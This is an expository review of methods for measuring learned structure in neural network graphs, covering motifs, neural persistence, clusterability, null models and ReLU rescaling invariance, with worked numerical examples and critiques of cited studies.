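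Moving the trained parameters from one fly's wiring to the matching neurons of another raised the median error to between 82° and 92°, even though networks could learn the task with either wiring. Without retraining, we might have concluded that three of the four flies had unsuitable wiring.

The researchers then tried a much smaller adjustment than full retraining, refitting only about 30 cell-type gains after each move to new wiring. They used networks trained with added noise, which made them less fragile. Between versions of the same fly's wiring that differed only in how weak connections were filtered, the median error fell from 45° to 8°. Between different flies, it fell only from 88° to 57°. Recovery thus depends on how many parameters retraining can change, so failing to recover when only a few can change doesn't show that the new wiring is unsuitable.

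### Triangles with different signs

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, studied the smallest directed clique, a triangle with edges a→b, a→c and b→c. They call this triangle a "loop", although it is not a directed cycle, and they compared two kinds. In a coherent loop, the direct effect of a on c has the same sign as its indirect effect through b. In an incoherent loop, the signs are opposite. Zhang, in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks*, describes the control, a "collider", as a loop without the edge between its two input units, which leaves only a→c and b→c.

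The project grew out of work on neuroevolution, in which an algorithm changes a network's wiring and weights over many generations. The evolved networks differed in how fast they learned and how well they tolerated noise, and these differences seemed to be related to their structure. The researchers had almost no control over which motifs evolved, so they analysed 882,000 separate motifs and, prompted by a reviewer, added 97,240 training runs on networks with fixed wiring.

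Incoherent loops could represent more functions than coherent ones and were numerically more stable. Networks built from coherent loops first learned the parts of the task where the output changes most steeply, which made them more sensitive to noise. Those built from incoherent loops learned more evenly. They also handled noise better during and after training, on tasks ranging from standard control problems to biological, chemical and medical applications. *Bio-inspired network structures for next-generation AI*, an account from KAUST, the university where the work began, mentions that incoherent motifs are abundant in natural systems.

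These findings are more about the signs of weights than about topology. Coherent and incoherent loops are the same directed clique, with the same degrees and Betti numbers, and changing the sign of one weight turns one into the other. Only the comparison with the collider changes the topology. A loop has one more connection than a collider, and therefore one more weight to train, its longest path has two steps instead of one, and it is a clique. If loops do better than colliders, any of these three differences could be the reason.

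The comparison between the two loops may have a confound of its own. If all units are linear, a small change ε in a changes c by

(w_ac + w_ab w_bc)ε,

where w_ac is the weight from a to c, and so on. If every weight is 1 or −1, the change is 2ε in size for a coherent loop and zero for an incoherent one, because the two routes cancel. Incoherent loops might therefore resist noise partly because they pass on less of any signal from a. A control could rescale the weights so that both kinds of loop respond equally strongly to their inputs. Weaker signals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since Zhang and colleagues also found that incoherent loops could represent more.

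A more direct test of cliques would move skip connections between the same two node layers, as in the example with x₁ and x₂. This would keep the depth, the degrees and the number of weights the same. But in a network with three node layers, a skip connection from an input to an output completes a triangle exactly when some hidden unit links the two. Removing the triangles therefore gives each input access to more outputs.

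Suppose that each layer has 100 units, and that each input connects to ten hidden units, each hidden unit to ten outputs, and each input directly to ten outputs through skip connections. With random connections, an input reaches about 65 outputs through the hidden units. A skip connection that completes a triangle leads to an output the input already reaches, so the input reaches about 65 outputs in total if all its skip connections complete triangles and about 75 if none do. With a second hidden layer connected just as densely, nearly every input would reach every output through the two hidden layers alone. The experimenter could then move the skip connections to create or remove triangles with almost no effect on which inputs each output can use, and train both the original and the rewired network from fresh weights.

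## Graphs built from weight magnitudes

Training doesn't change the unweighted graph of a fully connected network, so that graph can't reflect what the network has learned, but the sizes of the weights can. To build a weight-magnitude graph, we keep or rank connections by the absolute size of their weights. Weak connections drop out, and the remaining topology depends on which connections training has made strong.

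For example, two layers, P and Q, could each connect sending units a and b to receiving units x, y and z, using the same six weights in different places.

| Layer | a→x | a→y | a→z | b→x | b→y | b→z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Q | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The layers are identical as unweighted graphs, each with one piece and two loops. Dropping every weight below 0.5 leaves four edges in each layer. In P these edges form a loop through a, x, b and y, and z is isolated, so β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 1. In Q they join all five units without a loop, so β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.

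The result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, both layers lose the edge of weight 0.7, leaving each with two pieces and no loops. To avoid choosing a threshold, we can add the edges one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and record each weight at which two pieces merge or a loop closes. This growing series of graphs is called a filtration, and tracking features through it is called persistent homology.

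### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, turned this idea into a single number for each layer. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the network, so all values lie between 0 and 1. They then add a layer's edges from strongest to weakest. Every unit starts as its own piece, and each new edge either joins two pieces or closes a loop. The edges that join pieces make up the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the greatest total weight that connects all the units without a loop. Neural persistence is

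NP = (1 + Σ (1 − w)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the weights w in the tree and p is usually 2. The 1 at the front stands for the last remaining piece, which never merges with another.

In P, the edges of weight 1, 0.9 and 0.8 join pieces, the edge of 0.7 closes a loop, and one of the two edges of 0.1 has to bring in z. The tree therefore contains 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and

NP = √(1 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81) ≈ 1.36.

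In Q, the four strongest edges already connect everything, so

NP = √(1 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 1.07.

P has the higher value because the tree must include z, which has no strong connection. To compare layers of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide the value by an upper bound, which is 2 for a layer with five units. They average over the layers to get a value for the whole network.

They found that the neural persistence of single-layer classifiers trained on MNIST was clearly different from that of random matrices, while classifiers whose training had diverged looked like random ones. They also proposed using the growth of neural persistence to decide when to stop training. Researchers normally decide this with a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training, so a measure that needs only the weights would be convenient.

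Neural persistence does not record the loops. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) follows networks through training with a related method that also records the weight at which each loop disappears. It measures change by the distance between the recorded weights at successive times. This distance depends on the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. Unless we normalise the weights first, doubling all of them produces a large distance, even though the order of the edges by weight stays the same.

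### How much of the measure is topology

Neural persistence can change a lot while the tree stays the same. Suppose the largest weight in Q grows from 1 to 2 and the others don't change. After division by the new maximum, the tree weights are 1, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, and neural persistence rises from 1.07 to 1.44. This increase is larger than the one from rearranging Q into P, even though the same four edges still join the same units in the same order.

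In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) investigated how far such effects explain neural persistence in trained networks. They proved bounds on the measure that depend mostly on the largest weight in each row and column of the weight matrix. These maxima are affected by the variance of the weights, which does not depend on how the weights are arranged, and by whether the arrangement concentrates the large weights on a few units.

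Shuffling all the weights within a layer keeps their variance but destroys their arrangement, so it can separate the effects of the two. The first test used linear classifiers, which connect pixels directly to classes, with 20 trained on each of three image datasets: MNIST, EMNIST (which adds letters) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). Shuffling changed neural persistence by much more than the differences between training runs, so these classifiers have a learned arrangement.

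Within each dataset, however, the logarithm of the weight variance explained about 99 per cent of the variation in neural persistence between classifiers. The two results are compatible because classifiers trained on the same images give large weights to the same informative pixels, so their weights share an arrangement and differ mainly in variance.

Girrbach and colleagues trained 20 deeper networks on each dataset for every combination of three depths, four hidden-layer widths and two activation functions. They then tested, layer by layer, whether shuffling changed the distribution of neural persistence.

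| Layers tested | Tests | Tests that found a change |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, connected to the pixels | 72 | 60 |
| All later layers | 144 | 0 |

The arrangement of weights in the later layers has little effect on neural persistence. Shuffling them mostly changed it by less than 0.02, about as much as a new training run would. None of the 144 tests found a change at the 5 per cent level, although chance alone would produce about seven. The choice of test could explain this. It is designed for independent samples, but each shuffled layer has the same weights as its original, which makes the two sets of values more alike. The results may therefore slightly understate the effect of shuffling, and a paired comparison might detect small differences.

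The positive result for first layers doesn't necessarily reflect higher-order structure either. Bertamini and colleagues observe that a null model tests the properties it randomises while holding the rest fixed. Shuffling a whole weight matrix also evens out the total weight at each unit. In MNIST the pixels near the border are nearly always blank, so uneven totals alone may explain the change.

If the arrangement of the weights hardly matters in most layers, their variance should be about as useful as neural persistence, and it was. When Girrbach and colleagues used variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training, training lasted two epochs (passes through the data) longer on average and test accuracy was slightly higher. Variance was also about as good at distinguishing networks trained with different settings. Some later work overlooks these results. *A Persistent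 Homology Design Space for 3D Point Cloud Deep Learning* (2026), for example, still describes neural persistence as a measure that correlates with generalisation and can guide early stopping.

### Measuring the whole network at once

Averaging over layers also ignores how the layers fit together. If we reorder the columns of one weight matrix and leave the next matrix alone, every layer keeps exactly the same neural persistence. Yet this reordering, the C2 edit of Girish Kumar and Najan, changed the predicted class for most inputs in their small networks. Two networks can therefore have identical neural persistence and compute very different functions.

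Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, that considers the whole network:

1. In each layer, subtract the mean weight and divide by the standard deviation, so that differences in variance between layers disappear.
2. Take absolute values and divide by the largest in the network.
3. For each input and output, find the weakest connection on every path between them, and keep the largest of these values.
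4. Put these values in a table with a row for each input and a column for each output, and apply the formula for neural persistence.

For example, suppose an input and an output are connected by two paths, one with weights 0.9 and 0.3 and the other with weights 0.6 and 0.5. The weakest connections on these paths are 0.3 and 0.5, so the entry is the larger of these, 0.5. If we add edges from strongest to weakest, a complete path between the two units first appears at this threshold.

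The new measure no longer follows the variance of the weights, but using it as a stopping rule made no practical difference. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it is still hard to judge how well a network generalises, or even whether training has converged, from its parameters alone.

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, November 2026) reached a similar result with a different construction. It treats each unit's incoming weights as the coordinates of a point and studies the shape of the resulting cloud, so a loop in the cloud is not a loop in the network's wiring. Gogulapati trained 15 networks on Fashion-MNIST: five with correct labels, five with labels shuffled once, and five with labels reshuffled at every epoch.

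In the third hidden layer, the networks with correct labels had more persistent loops in all five sets of matched runs. With only five sets, the test's smallest possible p-value was 0.0625, so the difference could not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Gogulapati also tried to identify the type of labels from the first five epochs, and was correct for 9 of the 15 networks using topological features, 10 using ordinary measurements such as loss and weight size, and 9 using both. This gives no evidence that topology helps, but the experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

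### Clusters of strongly connected units

Clustering is another feature that we can measure in a weight-magnitude graph, and here the evidence for learned structure is better. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, ignored the direction of the connections and used an algorithm to divide the units into 12 groups. They scored the division by its normalised cut,

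n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ) is the total absolute weight of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the total weights at its units. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

Each trained network was compared with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within layers. The table shows averages over five networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST and pruned to a tenth of their connections. Dropout switches off random units during training, L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. In the last row, the initial weights were already stronger within groups than between them.

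| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | More clusterable than all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 98.4% |
| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 | 97.9% |
| L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 | 98.1% |
| L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 | 98.2% |
| Clusterable initial weights | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 | 98.3% |

Networks trained with dropout had n-cuts more than 20 standard deviations below those of their shuffled copies, but the difference in structure is modest. About 70 per cent of a group's connection weight went to units outside the group in the trained networks, compared with 77 per cent in the copies. The L2 figures also involve some selection, because Filan and colleagues retrained a few networks whose n-cut was near zero until it was clearly above zero. In those networks, small groups of units had almost separated from the rest.

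Among convolutional networks, none of the small pruned ones trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, but each of the six large ones trained on ImageNet was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

Shuffling all the weights of a pruned network changes both its mask and its weight placement. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), also compared the trained networks with copies in which only the non-zero weights were shuffled, which kept the mask. The trained networks were the most clusterable, followed by the copies with the original mask and then the fully shuffled copies. Both the mask and the placement of weights on it therefore contribute to the clusters. The result also depends on the number of groups the network is divided into. With two groups instead of 4, 7, 10 or 12,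 none of the networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

The clusters come from learning, including memorisation of arbitrary labels, and not just from the training algorithm. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies.

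### Motif counts

Motif counts also depend on which graph and null model researchers choose. Zambra and colleagues, who found that diamonds stood out in small trained networks, had to decide which weights counted as connections. They fitted a normal curve to the weights and discarded those where the curve was above 55 per cent of its peak. If the weights follow a normal distribution, this removes everything within about 1.09 standard deviations of the mean, or 73 per cent of the connections. They chose the cut-off as a compromise between including small weights and keeping computing time manageable.

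They used the same cut-offs before and after training. With one of their initialization schemes, fewer weights fell in the extreme categories before training than after. The graphs they compared therefore probably had different numbers of edges, which can change motif scores even if the edges are placed at random.

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, studied pruned networks, in which the missing connections have actually been removed. They trained 350 networks, each from different random weights, to calculate the forces a hawkmoth needs for controlled flight. They gradually removed the smallest weights until 2 per cent remained, retraining the networks as they went. They counted eight connection patterns in each network and compared the counts with those in 1,000 random networks that had the same number of units and connections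 in each layer.

All 350 networks had similar profiles. Chains of consecutive connections were rarer than in the random networks, and the other patterns were more common, typically by well over ten standard deviations. These included pairs of connections that converge on or diverge from one unit, two units that both connect to the same two others, and diamonds.

But the random networks didn't preserve degrees, and degrees alone determine five of the eight counts. A unit with k incoming connections has k(k − 1)/2 converging pairs. Two units with five incoming connections each give 10 + 10 = 20 pairs, while units with nine and one give 36 + 0 = 36. An excess of converging pairs therefore shows only that some units have many more incoming connections than others. The same reasoning applies to diverging pairs and to triples that converge or diverge.

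The number of two-step chains is the sum, over the middle units, of in-degree times out-degree. A shortage of these chains means that units with many incoming connections tend to have few outgoing ones. Double-edge swaps within each mask would leave all five counts unchanged. Of the eight patterns, only the three-step chains, the diamonds and the pattern of two units with two shared targets could differ in count, so only these three could reveal structure beyond degrees.

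Zahn and colleagues asked whether the motif profile is characteristic of the task, but they trained every network on the same task with the same pruning method, so the similarity between the networks could come from either. They left the relation between motifs and function to future work.

### The same function with a different graph

Every measure that depends on weight sizes has a more basic problem, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes its weights but not the network's function. For example, a unit might have one incoming weight of 0.9, one outgoing weight of 0.2 and a bias of zero. Dividing the incoming weight by 3 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 3 gives 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the incoming edge before the rescaling and only the outgoing edge after it.

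Rescaling can create or destroy loops in the same way. If the four edges of a diamond a→b→d, a→c→d all have weight 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the loop. Halving b's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight gives 0.3 and 1.2, so the edge a→b falls below the threshold and the loop disappears. The topology of a weight-magnitude graph is therefore not determined by the function the network computes.

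Pruning reduces the graph's sensitivity to rescaling but doesn't eliminate it. A deleted connection has weight zero, so rescaling a pruned network can't restore it. But rescaling the network before pruning can change which connections are smallest, and so which ones pruning removes.

In practice, training constrains the scales. Let u be the list of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias, and v the list of its outgoing weights. Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the loss L unchanged, so the gradients satisfy u·∂L/∂u = v·∂L/∂v. During gradient descent with very small steps, the squared lengths of u and v therefore change at the same rate, so their difference keeps its initial value. Networks trained this way from the same kind of random initial weights should have broadly comparable scales. Adam, larger steps and regularisation don't preserve this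 difference exactly, so comparing networks trained by different methods is riskier.

### Remedies for rescaling

The table applies several measures to the unit above, with an input of 1.

| Measure | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | 0.9 in, 0.2 out | 0.3 in, 0.6 out |
| Absolute weights after setting the incoming one to 1 | 1 in, 0.18 out | 1 in, 0.18 out |
| Weakest connection on the path | 0.2 | 0.3 |
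| Product of the weights on the path | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Absolute weight times the sender's output | 0.9 in, 0.18 out | 0.3 in, 0.18 out |

One remedy is to put every network on a standard scale before building the graph, so that all rescaled versions of a network give the same graph. Filan and colleagues did this in an experiment that trained networks to be more clusterable, because otherwise training could have lowered the n-cut by rescaling alone. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

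But the choice of standard scale is arbitrary, and it affects the topology. With a threshold of 0.5, scaling our unit so that its incoming weight is 1 keeps only the incoming edge, and scaling it so that its outgoing weight is 1 keeps only the outgoing edge. Making the two weights equal, at about 0.42 each, keeps neither edge. Researchers who use one standard scale should check that their conclusion holds under another.

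Gogulapati divided each unit's list of incoming weights by its length without adjusting the next layer, and notes that this doesn't remove all the effects of rescaling. Suppose two units have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45° apart. If we rescale the first sending unit so that its outgoing weights grow tenfold, they become (10, 1) and (10, 0), which are less than 6° apart, and dividing by length doesn't restore the original angle.

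Multiplying the weights along a path avoids the need for a standard scale, because the scaling factors cancel at each hidden unit. Deep graph persistence uses the weakest connection on the path, which still depends on the scales of individual units, and standardising whole layers can't correct for that. Using the product instead would solve this. To get a graph of single connections, we could score each one by adding up the products of all the paths through it, as the SynFlow pruning method does.

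However, path products describe the paths a signal could take through a network, whether or not the network uses them. A path through a ReLU network carries a signal only when every hidden unit on it is active, and different inputs activate different units.

The last row of the table shows each weight multiplied by the activation of the sending unit, which is that unit's output for a given input. This keeps the outgoing edge at 0.18, because the unit's output falls as its outgoing weight rises, but the incoming edge still changes from 0.9 to 0.3. To fix this, we could divide each contribution by the total size of all contributions to the receiving unit, including its constant. The graph would then show shares, which rescaling doesn't affect.

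Girrbach and colleagues used activation-weighted graphs to detect whether a batch of images had been corrupted. For batches of 100 MNIST images with one kind of added noise, their path-based measure detected the corruption 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for an older method that averages over layers. Standardising the weighted connections within each layer raised the older method to 75.1 per cent, so following whole paths added only a little in this case. The measure was less successful with subtler changes such as rotation. Each input also gives a different graph, so describing the whole network requires choosing a set of inputs and a way to combine their graphs.

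### Signs and small weights

Most of these measures use absolute values, so they can't distinguish connections that reinforce each other from connections that cancel. In a diamond with paths a→b→d and a→c→d, all four weights equal to 1, ReLU hidden units and a positive input a, the output unit d receives a + a = 2a. If the weight on c→d is −1 instead, d receives a − a = 0. The two networks have the same weight-magnitude graph, loop and neural persistence, but only the first passes on the signal. Ignoring signs is a serious omission, since Jankowski and colleagues found that moving the signs of trained weights reduced accuracy to chance even on an easy task.

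Some measures use the signs of the weights. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (2025) measures how far the signs in pretrained image networks are from a balanced pattern, in which every loop has an even number of negative connections, ignoring direction. Of the two diamonds above, only the first is balanced. The paper compares each network with versions that have shuffled or redrawn weights. Signs are also more stable than magnitudes, because rescaling by a positive number never changes them.

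Dropping weak connections can also remove much of what a unit responds to. If a unit has one incoming weight of 1 and 100 incoming weights of 0.05, and all its inputs are 1, the strong connection contributes 1 and the weak ones together contribute 5. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the strong connection. Setting the dropped weights to zero in the network and measuring its accuracy tests whether they matter. If accuracy collapses, the graph omits connections that the network's accuracy depends on, and the graph's topology poorly describes the working network.

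### Learned organisation and dependence

A difference in n-cut or motif counts between a trained network and its shuffled copies shows that training has organised the weights. Both measures can be computed without running the copies, so the difference doesn't show that the network depends on this organisation.

The clusterability results suggest that accuracy on MNIST, an easy task, depends little on the overall degree of clustering. Across the five kinds of training in the table, the n-cut ranged from 5.75 to 10.06, while average accuracy stayed between 97.9 and 98.4 per cent. But each trained network might still depend on the particular clusters it has.

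*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* acknowledges this gap and describes an experiment on one network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers divided the network into ten clusters and disabled the part of a cluster that lay in one hidden layer by setting all its incoming weights to zero. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drops from disabling 100 random sets of the same number of units in that layer. Disabling some parts of clusters reduced accuracy by over a percentage point, and by more than disabling any of the 100 random sets.

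The random sets matched the clusters in number of units but not in total weight, so some clusters may have mattered only because their units were more strongly connected. The experiment also removes the units themselves, so it can show that a group of units is important but not that the network depends on their being clustered.

A better-matched experiment could compare exchanges of weights that weaken the clusters with exchanges that leave them intact. Suppose two hidden units exchange all their outgoing weights but keep their incoming ones. If both units belong to the same cluster, the total weight within and between clusters doesn't change, so the n-cut of that division stays the same. If they belong to different clusters, the n-cut generally changes. Both kinds of exchange preserve the set of weights and the neural persistence of every layer.

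The two kinds of exchange must also change the weights by the same amount. If the outgoing weights of the two units are p and q, the size of the change is √2 times the length of p − q. Units in the same cluster probably have more similar outgoing weights, so exchanges within clusters would tend to change the weights less, and the experimenter would have to choose pairs for which the changes are equal in size.
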